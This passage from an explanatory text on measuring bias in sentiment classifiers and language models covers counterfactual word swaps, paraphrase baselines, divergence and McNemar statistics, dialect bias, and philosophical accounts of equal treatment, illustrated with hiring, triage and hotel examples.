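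Free-text answers may have no label to compare. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compares how often chatbots refuse requests from people of different identities, and how positive and how discouraging their replies are. It measures positivity with VADER, the word-list tool whose scores fell when Narayanan Venkit and colleagues added clinical terms for disabilities. If a chatbot repeats a user's words "hearing loss" in a kind reply, VADER may rate that reply lower than an equally kind one to someone else. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares the content of replies and tests whether they differ more between groups than within one group.

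The developers of the best-known models mostly rely on BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Each question appears once with too little information to answer it, where the correct choice is to say so, and once with enough information. Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) write in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* that nearly every major model report includes BBQ. The test avoids the dispute about whether two sentences deserve the same label, because each question was written to have one defensible answer.

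However, Deng and colleagues found that a model can get a near-perfect score on BBQ by learning its format, without becoming fairer. Adding a single solved example to the instructions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, raised its accuracy from 79.9% to 99.0%, above the 96.1% of the version that its developer had trained extensively to follow instructions. Flip rates have a similar weakness, since a classifier that gives every text the same label has a flip rate of zero. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which measures flips in models that simulate how different groups respond to misinformation, warns that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness and that a flip doesn't always come from a stereotype.

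## Telling an effect of identity from chance and thresholds

Whether a man's sentence and a woman's get different labels depends on both the gap between their scores and the decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce a label mismatch, while scores of 0.95 and 0.55 do not.

Even a wide gap may not be due to gender. Classifiers also change their scores after typos and harmless rewording, and some language models give different answers to the same text. To attribute a mismatch to the group, a tester needs to know how often the label would have changed anyway.

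### Cut-offs for score differences

Testers can also set a limit on the score difference to catch wide gaps, such as the one between 0.95 and 0.55. Kardkovács and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 and write that a larger difference "is considered significant". They cite a doctoral thesis that proposes a limit of 0.05, but they give no reason for either number.

A limit on single pairs misses small differences that always go the same way. In the 2018 competition that used the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the systems that consistently favoured one gender did so by 0.03 or less on average, which is below both limits. Suppose a classifier scores every post about a female candidate 0.03 too low. Few pairs will fail, but a newspaper that averages ten thousand posts about each candidate will find her 0.03 less popular than she is. Another classifier might score the woman's version 0.06 higher in half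 the pairs and 0.06 lower in the rest. It fails every pair at the limit of 0.05, but the differences cancel out in the newspaper's averages.

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) tested sentiment classifiers in five languages on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and shaded a band on their charts around an average difference of zero. A model reaches the edge of the band if 3 pairs in 100 move from one end of the scale to the other, or if 12 in 100 move by one step. The researchers call the band's width "an arbitrary choice" and say that what counts as no bias depends on the application. Parziale and colleagues likewise tell testers to derive the limit from the context of the test.

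The context can justify a limit on the score gap through the gap's consequences or through the classifier's ordinary variation. If a platform ranks applicants by score, the smallest gap that regularly changes their order matters. If it shows employers only a label, a change of label matters. As for ordinary variation, if replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" typically moves a score by 0.1, a gap of 0.05 after a change of name is unremarkable, but if such edits typically move it by only 0.01, the same gap needs an explanation. Of the two approaches, only the comparison with ordinary variation helps to show what caused a gap.

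### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that tests with counterfactual pairs need such a comparison because a tester can't edit a patient's gender in a text, only the words. Writing "female" for "male", swapping the pronouns and changing the first name all make the patient a woman, but each edit may also change how common the words are or how well they fit the rest of the sentence. Because of these incidental changes, two ways of making the same patient a woman may produce different answers. Drug trials give some patients a placebo for a similar reason, since taking any pill can change how a patient feels.

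Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase as the placebo. They measure what share of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) the gender swap changes. They then have a language model, GPT-5.2, reword the original, changing about the same share of tokens but keeping the meaning and the patient's gender. The model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the swap's share. One patient described "a somewhat intense ache" in the arms. The swap changed one of that text's 58 tokens, and the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

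Matching the length of an identity swap to that of the paraphrase it is compared with matters because longer edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of a small model on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a swap with a longer paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of identity, and comparing it with a shorter one would overstate it.

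One test of the method used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's sex should not affect the diagnosis. A model with 8 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. Chance could easily explain the difference of about seven questions, so the 14.9% rate is not good evidence of gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often, 7.4% of the time after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time, so gender probably did have some effect on the larger model, even though it changed its answers after gender swaps about half as often as the smaller one.

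Yang and colleagues also reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier study that concluded that gender and writing style influence language models' medical advice. The data consist of 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should see a doctor, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests comparing the edits with the paraphrases. Only 5 stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. All 5 concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender.

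A simpler check is to run the unchanged text several times and see how often the answer varies. On the MedPerturb data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than re-running did, but 12 of those 14 had no more effect than a paraphrase. The two checks also use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference. Re-running an ordinary sentiment classifier is no use, because it gives the same text the same score every time. Its scores can still be sensitive to wording, so paraphrases are the appropriate baseline.

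Finding no difference between a gender swap and a paraphrase does not prove that gender has no effect. A hundred descriptions are too few to detect a modest effect, and a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which raises the flip rate that the swap has to exceed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. To check that their method can detect a strong effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

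Sometimes a group word has more effect than a neutral edit. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) tested five language models on the same texts with "White", "Black" or "standing" inserted at the same place. The models' average F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Inserting an extra word cannot by itself explain those rises. But a single neutral word is a weak control, because another might have had a larger effect.

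### Why divergence measures detect more than flip rates

Flip rates miss any change that does not cross the threshold, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 in the probability of "positive". Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities, for instance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_c log₂(P_c / M_c) + ½ Σ Q_c log₂(Q_c / M_c)

P and Q are the probabilities the classifier gives to each label c for the two sentences, and M is their average. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if the classifier is certain of a different label for each sentence.

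Applied to the pairs at the start of this section, the divergence reverses the verdict of the label mismatch rule:

| Probability of "positive" | Labels | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Different | 0.0003 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | Same | 0.17 |

Every text contributes to a divergence measure, including those too far from the threshold to flip. In simulations where Yang and colleagues knew the true size of the effect, divergence measures detected moderate effects that flip rates nearly always missed. Flip rates do worst when a model gives almost everyone the same answer. The smaller model, for example, answered "yes" to the question about medical resources for 99 of the 100 patients, and a small shift in its confidence would hardly ever turn a "yes" into a "no".

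The clearest gender effect in their study was of this kind. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. But turning a man's biography into a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, and with that many biographies, chance could not plausibly explain the shift. A shift of that size would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few biographies started near 50%, so few answers changed.

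This is strong evidence that gender affects the model, but only weak evidence that it affects many labels. The effect could matter more for vaguer biographies, or for a company that used the model's probabilities directly. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model and 1,724 biographies, the divergence measures still showed the effect, but the extra flips were no longer significant. A tester who reported only flips might therefore have concluded that the smaller model was unbiased.

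Divergence measures work only when the model's probabilities are available. Ordinary sentiment classifiers usually supply them, but the makers of some large language models, such as Claude, do not. The measures also don't show the direction of a shift, so Yang and colleagues used a separate regression to find that the shift went against women.

Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures sensitivity, not whether the sensitivity is appropriate. A sentiment classifier that labels "That's so gay" negative and "That's so straight" neutral will probably show a large divergence, well beyond what a paraphrase would cause, and both labels will be right. The comparison can support the premise that the group mentioned caused a mismatch, but measuring the classifier alone cannot settle the separate question of whether the group should have made a difference.

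### Flips in one direction and flips in both

Suppose a tester runs two classifiers on 1,000 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair about a woman and the other about a man. Each classifier gives different labels to the two sentences in 150 pairs, a flip rate of 15%. The first classifier labels the woman's sentence less favourably in 75 of those pairs and the man's in the other 75. The second labels the woman's sentence less favourably in 140 pairs and the man's in 10, so only the second favours men overall.

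McNemar's test measures this difference. If b flips go against women and c go against men, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If gender does not affect the direction of the flips, each is equally likely to go either way, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 less than 5% of the time. The 75–75 split gives 0, and the 140–10 split gives 130² / 150, or about 113, which would almost never occur by chance. With 150 flips, a split of 88 to 62 is already enough for significance.

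The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but BiasFinder's pairs often are not, since one odd label can produce thirty flips in the same direction. A tester should count such a cluster as one piece of evidence, or the statistic will be far too large.

Direction matters even more for language models that choose their answers partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, had a small Claude model make medical decisions about the same patients ten times. When they compared two runs with identical input, 8.7% of the decisions differed. Across six models from five companies, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They call this the instability floor and prove that, for a yes-or-no decision, a real effect raises the expected flip rate above the floor by only the square of its size:

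expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a model labels the man's version of a sentence positive 60% of the time and the woman's version 50% of the time. The expected flip rate between the versions is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. But if the model reads the woman's version twice, its two labels also differ 50% of the time, so the flip rate doesn't reveal the ten-point bias. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would label only the man's version positive in about 300 and only the woman's in about 200, and McNemar's test would easily detect that difference.

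| Flips against women | Flips against men | Flip rate | Net difference | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 15% | 0 points | 0 |
| 140 | 10 | 15% | 13 points | 113 |
| 300 | 200 | 50% | 10 points | 20 |

Real models show the same contrast, and the one with the higher flip rate can be the less biased in direction. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports how language models judged the urgency of emergency patients before and after the patients' gender and name were changed. Nemotron-3-Super changed its judgement in 43% to 45% of pairs, depending on the patients' race, but it underrated women's and men's urgency almost equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its judgement in only 11% to 15% of pairs, yet it underrated women's urgency about two to three times as often as men's.

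A consistent difference can also be very small. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) reports that models were about 1.1% more likely to rate a case as less severe when the patient was female. An effect this small is hard to detect in a few hundred pairs, but it could affect many people in a national health service.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call a sentiment model biased if changing the group changes the sentiment "systematically over many counterfactuals". They average the signed differences between the scores for the two versions of each sentence, so the direction of each change counts. Because an average hides the size of individual changes, they also chart which labels turn into which. In Japanese, an older type of classifier often went from neutral to very negative when the sentence mentioned a racial minority, while a classifier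 built on a pretrained language model made many smaller changes. Both were biased against minorities overall, but the large jumps are easier for a user to notice.

Yang and colleagues compare the sizes of changes in a model's answers, which can miss a consistent shift in one direction. In another reanalysis, they gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 70 decisions about people, of the kind a tester might use to look for discrimination. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. Their tests showed no significant difference between this change and a paraphrase, but the tests ignored the direction in which answers moved. If the paraphrases pushed some answers up and others down, while the change of race pushed most of them up, race still had an effect that paraphrasing did not. Comparing the signed changes would have helped to show whether this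 happened.

An even split does not show that a classifier is unbiased either, because two stereotypes can offset each other, as with the uncle's cooking and the aunt's speech. Finding no imbalance is reassuring only if the test could have detected one. In the second study of *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, and none was significant after correction. They showed that any effect on pain ratings was less than one point out of ten. But in their first study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

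### When rewording changes the verdict

A statistically significant difference between groups may still depend on the wording of one sentence pattern. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 40 new versions of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. For instance, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They trained a sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa and tested each template separately for a gender difference.

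The result changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. A significant difference in favour of men disappeared in 9 cases, one appeared in 3 cases where the original had none, and the difference reversed to favour women in 1 case. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that such measurements are brittle. They found similar instability in toxicity classification, where rewording the templates more than doubled one measure of unequal error across groups and lowered another by a quarter.

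The sentiment results are more consistent than the count of 13 suggests. Of the 40 new versions, 28 gave men significantly higher scores and only 1 gave women higher scores. A very small change in the numbers can also make a result lose significance, so a loss of significance does not always mean that the classifier behaved differently. Anyone who tested all the versions together would probably have concluded that the classifier favoured men, but a test with a single template could have led to any of three conclusions. A few rewordings also changed the meaning. For example, a person who "is managing" a terrible situation sounds more capable than one who "found herself" in it.

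Kardkovács and colleagues interpret the same kind of evidence more hopefully, as a sign that rewording can uncover bias that the original sentence did not reveal. They found no detectable difference between a sentence beginning "He immersed himself in coding, creating intricate algorithms" and its female version. When they reordered the sentence to begin "Immersed in coding, he effortlessly created", a difference appeared. An average of about 118 original test cases failed per sentiment model. Another 51 failed only after a change of vocabulary, and 8 only after a change of sentence structure.

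These extra failures were rare, at about 1.4% of the 3,575 cases with new vocabulary and 0.9% of the 873 with new structure. Many of the vocabulary changes were not paraphrases, because the method deliberately reversed the sentiment of half the sentences. For example, a man who "strolled down the street" and admired the busy city became one who stood still and detested the calm. Some of the printed examples aren't sentiment mismatches either, because the model used in them labels emotions. It labeled a sentence about a couple at a concert "admiration" in one version and "joy" in the other, and both are positive.

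Rewording can make a mismatch appear or disappear, so a failure that shows up in only one wording is ambiguous. The classifier may have a bias that only some sentence structures bring out, or it may react erratically to wording in general, in which case the identity term made only a small difference that tipped the label. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend testing several paraphrases of each template. If the woman's version does worse in nine wordings out of ten, gender is the likely cause. If it does worse in five and better in five, the tester has mostly measured sensitivity to wording.

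### When an arbitrary flip harms someone

Suppose a hiring platform labels a reference letter positive when it is about Emily but negative when the same letter is about Lakisha, and Lakisha loses the job. The developer then shows that replacing "diligent" with "hard-working" changes labels as often as replacing the name does, and that name changes hurt white applicants as often as Black applicants. Lakisha could fairly object that neither finding helps her.

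She would be right about the harm. She would also be right that her name made the difference to that letter, if the classifier always gives the same text the same label and only the name changed. A comparison with paraphrases cannot refute this, but it is relevant to why the name mattered. The classifier may have treated "Lakisha" as a sign of race, or it may have reacted to an unfamiliar string of characters. Trying the letter with many other names would help distinguish these explanations, because a reaction to race should recur with most names common among Black women. With a language model that answers partly at random, even the claim about her own letter is uncertain, since the same letter about Emily might also have come out negative on another run.

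A white applicant who loses out because of a flip has the same complaint as a Black applicant who does, that an irrelevant word decided the outcome. Suppose a hiring platform tests 1,000 letters, each with a Black and a white name, and the label flips for 150 of them. The complaint applies to all 150, whether the flips split 75 to 75 or 140 to 10 between the two names. The full flip rate is the right measure of this complaint. The rate of flips caused by paraphrasing should not be subtracted, because a classifier that also flips at paraphrases is even less fit to decide who gets a job.

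How the flips split between the groups determines who bears the risk. With 140 flips against Black applicants, a Black applicant who sends ten different letters has about a 78% chance that at least one gets a worse label because of the name, if the letters are independent. For a white applicant, the chance is about 10%. With the even split, it is 54% for both. The split also affects the remedy. Having a person read every letter that scores near the threshold would prevent many arbitrary flips but leave a consistent difference in the remaining scores. To remove that difference, the developer has to change how the classifier responds to the names.

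## Equal labels and equal treatment

Suppose a hotel chain uses a sentiment classifier to decide which guest messages its staff should read first. One parent writes, "My deaf son slept through your fire alarm", and another writes, "My teenage son slept through your fire alarm". The classifier labels both messages neutral, so there is no label mismatch, and nobody reads either message. But if the labels are supposed to pick out bad experiences, both are wrong, and the error harms the first family more, because the teenager may wake up next time, while the deaf boy needs an alarm that flashes or shakes the bed.

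Equal labels can be unfair, either because both are wrong or because the same label harms one group more. The toxicity classifier whose developers hid identity terms from it flagged both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" as toxic. Both labels were wrong, and they probably harmed gay people more, because gay people have more reason to write the first sentence than straight people have to write the second.

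Unequal labels can also be harmless. If a student tests a classifier on 1,000 pairs for an assignment, finds 150 mismatches and deletes the results, no one gains or loses anything. The mismatches are still a good reason not to sell that classifier to a hiring platform, because they reveal a fault that could lead to injustice, depending on how people use the labels.

A tester can also find equality in one outcome and miss a difference in another. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, neither GPT-4 nor a version of LLaMA refused any request, whatever the user's identity. But GPT-4 hedged more with younger men, and the sentiment of LLaMA's replies varied more widely from group to group.

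### Who is harmed, and how

Anyone who calls a mismatch unfair should be able to say who is treated badly because of it. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) make this demand of the whole field, asking researchers to state why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what way, and to whom. They read 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that the reasons for calling something "bias" were often vague or inconsistent, and that many papers lacked a moral argument.

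They also distinguish two main kinds of harm. A system causes a harm of allocation when it distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, as when Lakisha loses a job because of the label on her reference letter. It causes a harm of representation when it portrays a group less favorably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognize that it exists. TextBlob causes a harm of representation when it scores "I am a black person" at −0.16, because it treats being Black as something bad, even if no decision depends on the score.

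Harms of allocation and harms of representation require different evidence. To establish a harm of allocation, a tester has to trace the label to a decision and find out who acts on it. A harm of representation depends on who sees the output and how they will interpret it.

Philosophers disagree about whether unequal treatment can wrong someone it doesn't harm. Lippert-Rasmussen (2014), in *Born Free and Equal?*, holds that wrongful discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Hellman (2008), in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which depends on what an act expresses in its social setting. Neither view gives much reason to condemn the student's deleted results. The two views could imply different judgments of a platform that labels Lakisha's letter negative because of her name but hires her anyway. She has lost nothing, but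 the platform may have treated her as a lesser candidate.

The person whom a label harms is often not the person whom the sentence mentions:

| Use of the label | Who bears the consequences | Does swapping the group mentioned test this use? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring reference letters | The applicant in the letter | Yes |
| Choosing which complaints to answer first | The writer | Only when writers mention their own group |
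| Screening messages for signs of depression | The writer | Only when writers mention their own group |
| Measuring how the press treats a politician | The politician, and readers who rely on the result | Yes, if the swapped sentence still makes sense |

A single mismatch can also harm two sets of people in opposite ways. Suppose a housing company follows up only the complaints its classifier labels negative. "My Black neighbour plays loud music every night" gets a negative label, and the same sentence about a white neighbour gets a neutral one. Black tenants then receive more visits from management, while people who live next to noisy white tenants get no help. Calling the classifier "biased against Black people" describes only the first injustice.

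### Writers whom a word swap leaves out

To find out whether a classifier misreads people who write in a particular English dialect, a researcher has to keep the message constant and change the dialect, rather than swap identity terms.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada did this for decisions about housing. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed them about the work. Abdullah describes US telephone experiments from the late 1990s onward in which callers asked landlords about advertised flats. Landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about their income.

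The Dalhousie researchers adapted a method from the 1960s called matched guise, in which people rate recordings of the same words in different accents (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). Abdullah and Orji created 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They tested ten language models whose weights anyone can download. For each sentence, they measured how strongly a model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady", first as a possible tenant, then as a neighbour and as a roommate. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

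Earlier research had compared only Standard American with African American English, so it was unclear whether models were reacting to race or to prestige. The Nigerian varieties help separate the two. If a model reacts to signs that a writer is Black, both Nigerian varieties should count against the writer. If it reacts to low prestige, Pidgin should count against the writer much more than Nigerian Standard English does.

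Orji slightly overstates the case in saying that, because the four versions mean the same, any difference in a model's response must come from the dialect. A dialect version can change many words and spellings at once, and Yang and colleagues found that longer edits change more answers even when the meaning stays the same. Testing a paraphrase in Standard American English that changes as many words would show how much of the difference comes from rewording alone. As with Lakisha's letter, though, someone who writes in Pidgin and loses a flat has a complaint whether the dialect or the amount of rewording caused the difference.

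The models in this study judged writers, but the design would work just as well for sentiment labels. Four versions of a restaurant review with the same meaning should get the same label, and a mismatch would be evidence about how the classifier treats people who write in different ways. Abdullah adds that the bias lies in the probabilities the models give to words, so a test of their finished answers wouldn't detect it.

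The way a company uses a model can make dialect bias worse. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes tests with tweets that express the same thing in Standard American and African American English. Models showed more bias when they rated the writers' traits from both tweets together than from one tweet at a time. Sentiment tests normally run one sentence at a time, so they may understate the bias in a system that asks a language model to rank several applicants' letters side by side.

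Speech models can treat speakers unequally even when they say the same words. Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports on a University of Washington study of models from Google and OpenAI that score speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. A text classifier would give perfect transcripts of these readings the same label, so no test on the transcripts could reveal the problem.

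According to *The Dialect Tax* (2026), language models identify matched standard and dialect texts as having the same meaning, but perform worse on the dialect. The gaps build up at every stage, from splitting words into pieces through the first and later rounds of training to everyday use, so there may be no single fault to repair.

### Treating like cases alike

Much of the appeal of the label mismatch rule comes from an old principle, usually traced to Aristotle, that justice means treating like cases alike. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle has no content of its own.

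Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so "like cases" has to mean cases that are alike in the ways that matter for the treatment in question. The principle of treating like cases alike gives no guidance until we have a rule about who should get what, because we need that rule to know which ways matter. Once we have the rule, the principle is unnecessary, because we can apply the rule to each person separately and people who are alike under it will automatically get the same treatment.

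Westen's argument seems right for many counterfactual pairs. Suppose the rule is that a sentence is negative if it states that somebody is suffering. "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" are then both negative. If a classifier labels the second one neutral, we can explain what went wrong without mentioning the first. Comparing the two helped us find the error, as it does in metamorphic testing, but the error is that the classifier misapplied the rule, not that it treated the sentences unequally.

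Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* (1983), arguing in part that equality creates a presumption of equal treatment, so anyone who wants to treat people differently has to justify it. This presumption is useful when nobody has agreed on a rule, as is often the case with sentiment. It also suggests a modest reading of the label mismatch rule, in which the developer must explain a mismatch but the mismatch doesn't prove unfairness.

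Kenneth Simons's *Equality as a Comparative Right* (1985) offers a different defence, arguing that some claims are comparative, meaning that a person is entitled to something because someone else got it. An employer may owe nobody a bonus but still wrong a worker by giving a bonus only to an equally good colleague. Sentences that divide annotators fit this pattern. If a lukewarm reference letter could reasonably count as either positive or neutral, neither label is a mistake. But a platform that labels it positive for Emily and neutral for Lakisha gives Lakisha a complaint she wouldn't have if both letters had been labelled neutral. Westen could answer that the real rule is "ignore race", which again applies to each applicant separately. That answer works if race caused the difference. If the classifier was just erratic, it hasn't broken that rule, and Lakisha's complaint still seems to depend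 on what Emily got.

A platform can satisfy Lakisha's comparative claim by making Emily worse off. If it labels both letters negative, the inequality disappears but nobody benefits. Derek Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection. Developers also face a temptation to level down, because lowering the higher score closes a gap as effectively as raising the lower one.

The hotel applied one rule to both families without regard to disability, which satisfies what philosophers and lawyers call formal equality. Substantive equality also depends on whether the same rule leaves people in different circumstances with comparable opportunities or protection. The deaf boy was less safe than the other guests before the classifier labeled anything, and the equal labels left him that way. A label mismatch test can check formal equality for the words a tester swaps, but it can't check substantive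 equality, which here depends on facts about alarms and hearing that the test doesn't include.

Similar arguments apply to individual fairness. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), Will Fleisher argues that it can't be the definition of fairness, for four reasons:

- A system can treat similar people similarly and still treat them all unfairly.
- If developers learn the measure of similarity from people's judgements, they may build those people's prejudices into it.
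- Choosing the measure requires moral judgements that the definition was supposed to supply.
- For many tasks there may be no measure to find, because the values involved can't be put on one scale.

The third reason is close to Westen's argument. Reference letters illustrate the fourth, since there is no obvious way to put a number on how similar a letter that praises kindness is to one that praises skill. Fleisher would still keep individual fairness as one of several tools to be used together.

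Reuben Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that both kinds of fairness can follow from the same view of justice, contrary to the common belief that they conflict. Suppose pupils at crowded schools get shorter letters because their teachers have less time. If we think this disadvantage is unjust, we have a reason to treat a short letter from a crowded school as similar to a longer one from elsewhere, and to want pupils from both kinds of school to succeed equally often. If we instead think the shorter letters reflect weaker pupils, we will reject both corrections. The apparent conflict arises when people apply the two measures without asking where the differences come from.

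Binns also distinguishes individual fairness from what lawyers call individual justice, the duty to judge each case on its own facts. A classifier can't do this, because it scores every letter by generalizing from other letters. Lakisha may therefore object to the automatic scoring of her letter even if Emily's gets the same score.

### How practitioners choose between two kinds of fairness

Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, tested how 24 people who work with machine learning choose a fair model. Participants had to pick one of three classifiers to screen posts on a social network. The classifiers detected toxicity rather than sentiment. The researchers had trained one in the ordinary way, one to give a comment the same label when its identity terms change, and one to be about equally accurate on comments about different groups. They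 didn't tell participants how each classifier was trained, but showed them one set of results after another and asked them to choose after each one.

| What participants had just seen | Chose the ordinary model | Chose the individually fair model | Chose the group-fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all comments | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy on comments that mention certain minorities | 10 | 2 | 12 |
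| Labels for four sentences with identity terms swapped | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| The results of ten tests of their own | 9 | 11 | 4 |

At each of the first three steps, the most popular model was the one whose training matched the results participants were shown. But the two fair models performed almost the same. The individually fair model kept its label on 73.6% of comments when the identity term changed, and the group-fair model on 72.3%, compared with 49.7% for the ordinary model. Their accuracy on minority groups differed from their accuracy on all comments by an average of 4.5 and 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary model. Training for either kind of fairness improved both, as one might expect if Binns is right that they don't conflict in principle. Because the two fair models were so similar, participants who switched from one to the other were mostly responding to how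 the results were presented.

Participants' reasons differed as well. Most of those who preferred the ordinary model wanted to catch as many toxic posts as possible. Others worried about wrongly flagging harmless posts, and one wrote that a model with too many false alarms could "undermine the cause of fairness". In one of the groups the researchers displayed, the ordinary model caught 94.2% of the toxic comments but also flagged 40.5% of the harmless ones. Which model is fairer depends partly on whether one gives priority to protecting people from abuse or to keeping harmless posts from being removed.

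Ashktorab and colleagues noticed no asymmetric pairs among the sentences that participants wrote. Participants tried sentences that were clearly abusive or harmless whichever group they mentioned, so they never had to ask whether a change of label might be right. The researchers recommend that such tools prompt people to try asymmetric pairs. They could have used one of their own sentences as an example. "Real Americans? You mean white men, right?" reads as a jibe at people who think only white men count as American, but it loses that meaning when "white" is replaced with "gay" or "Latino".

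### When a fair model should distinguish groups

A model that never distinguishes groups can be wrong. For example, the United States has historically drafted only men. If a shop bans head coverings for its staff, American law may require an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues use cases like these to argue that fairness research has confused telling groups apart with discriminating against them. They call the ability to recognize differences that matter "difference awareness".

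The researchers built eight tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half the questions, the right answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. Four of the tests are descriptive, meaning that facts or laws determine the answers. One descriptive question asks whether a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The other four tests, including the one with the joke about loans, are normative, and their answers follow from values that the researchers state.

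Each model gets two scores:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

The first score, difference awareness, covers the questions where the groups differ. A is the number of times the model picks the expected group, B the times it picks the other group, and C the times it says there is no difference. D and E are the times it picks one group or the other when it should have treated them the same. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of 0. The two scores have to be read together, because a model can get a perfect score on one and a much lower score on the other. A model that always picks a group, and always the expected one where there is a difference, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A model that singles out a group only 100 times, correctly each time, scores 0.1 for difference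 awareness and 1 for contextual awareness.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues gave the tests to ten models. GPT-4o and the small model Gemma-2 9b had scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests, but seldom reached 0.75 on either of the new scores. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness, even on questions of fact. For example, a model's correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation would change to an incorrect one. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led models to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

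These models are old, but newer ones can have similar trouble. Zhang and colleagues think models often have the ability but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. Having models first decide whether the group mattered gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, though that score doesn't penalize distinguishing groups too often. On two of the four tests, giving models the correct decision made little difference to their final answers, so a model can evidently judge that a group matters without knowing how to answer.

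There is still a good case for treating groups identically by default. Zhang and colleagues accept that this guards against arbitrary discrimination. Wang and colleagues concede that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is itself unfair discrimination and makes group differences look fixed and legitimate. Inventing a reason to treat a group differently is also far easier than checking one, so Chemerinsky's burden of proof belongs with whoever wants an exception. In sentiment classification, that person can often meet the burden with evidence about how people use a phrase, such as "That's so gay".

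But the default also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is popular partly because it is easy to swap a group and see whether the output changes. A developer who does only that will miss cases like the deaf boy's.

A company that uses a sentiment classifier can often avoid the choice by keeping the labels equal and making the distinction later. "My manager won't let me wear my hijab" and "My manager won't let me wear my baseball cap" express much the same frustration, and "negative" is right for both. The employer's legal duties differ, but the time to consider them is when someone decides how to respond. The hotel could likewise label both parents' messages negative and have its staff answer first any message about a guest who can't hear the alarm. Wang and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least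 advantaged, which would support answering those messages first. Changing the sentiment label to get the same result would be a mistake, because it would mislead anyone who later used the labels to study guests' feelings.

### Scoring contact-centre staff

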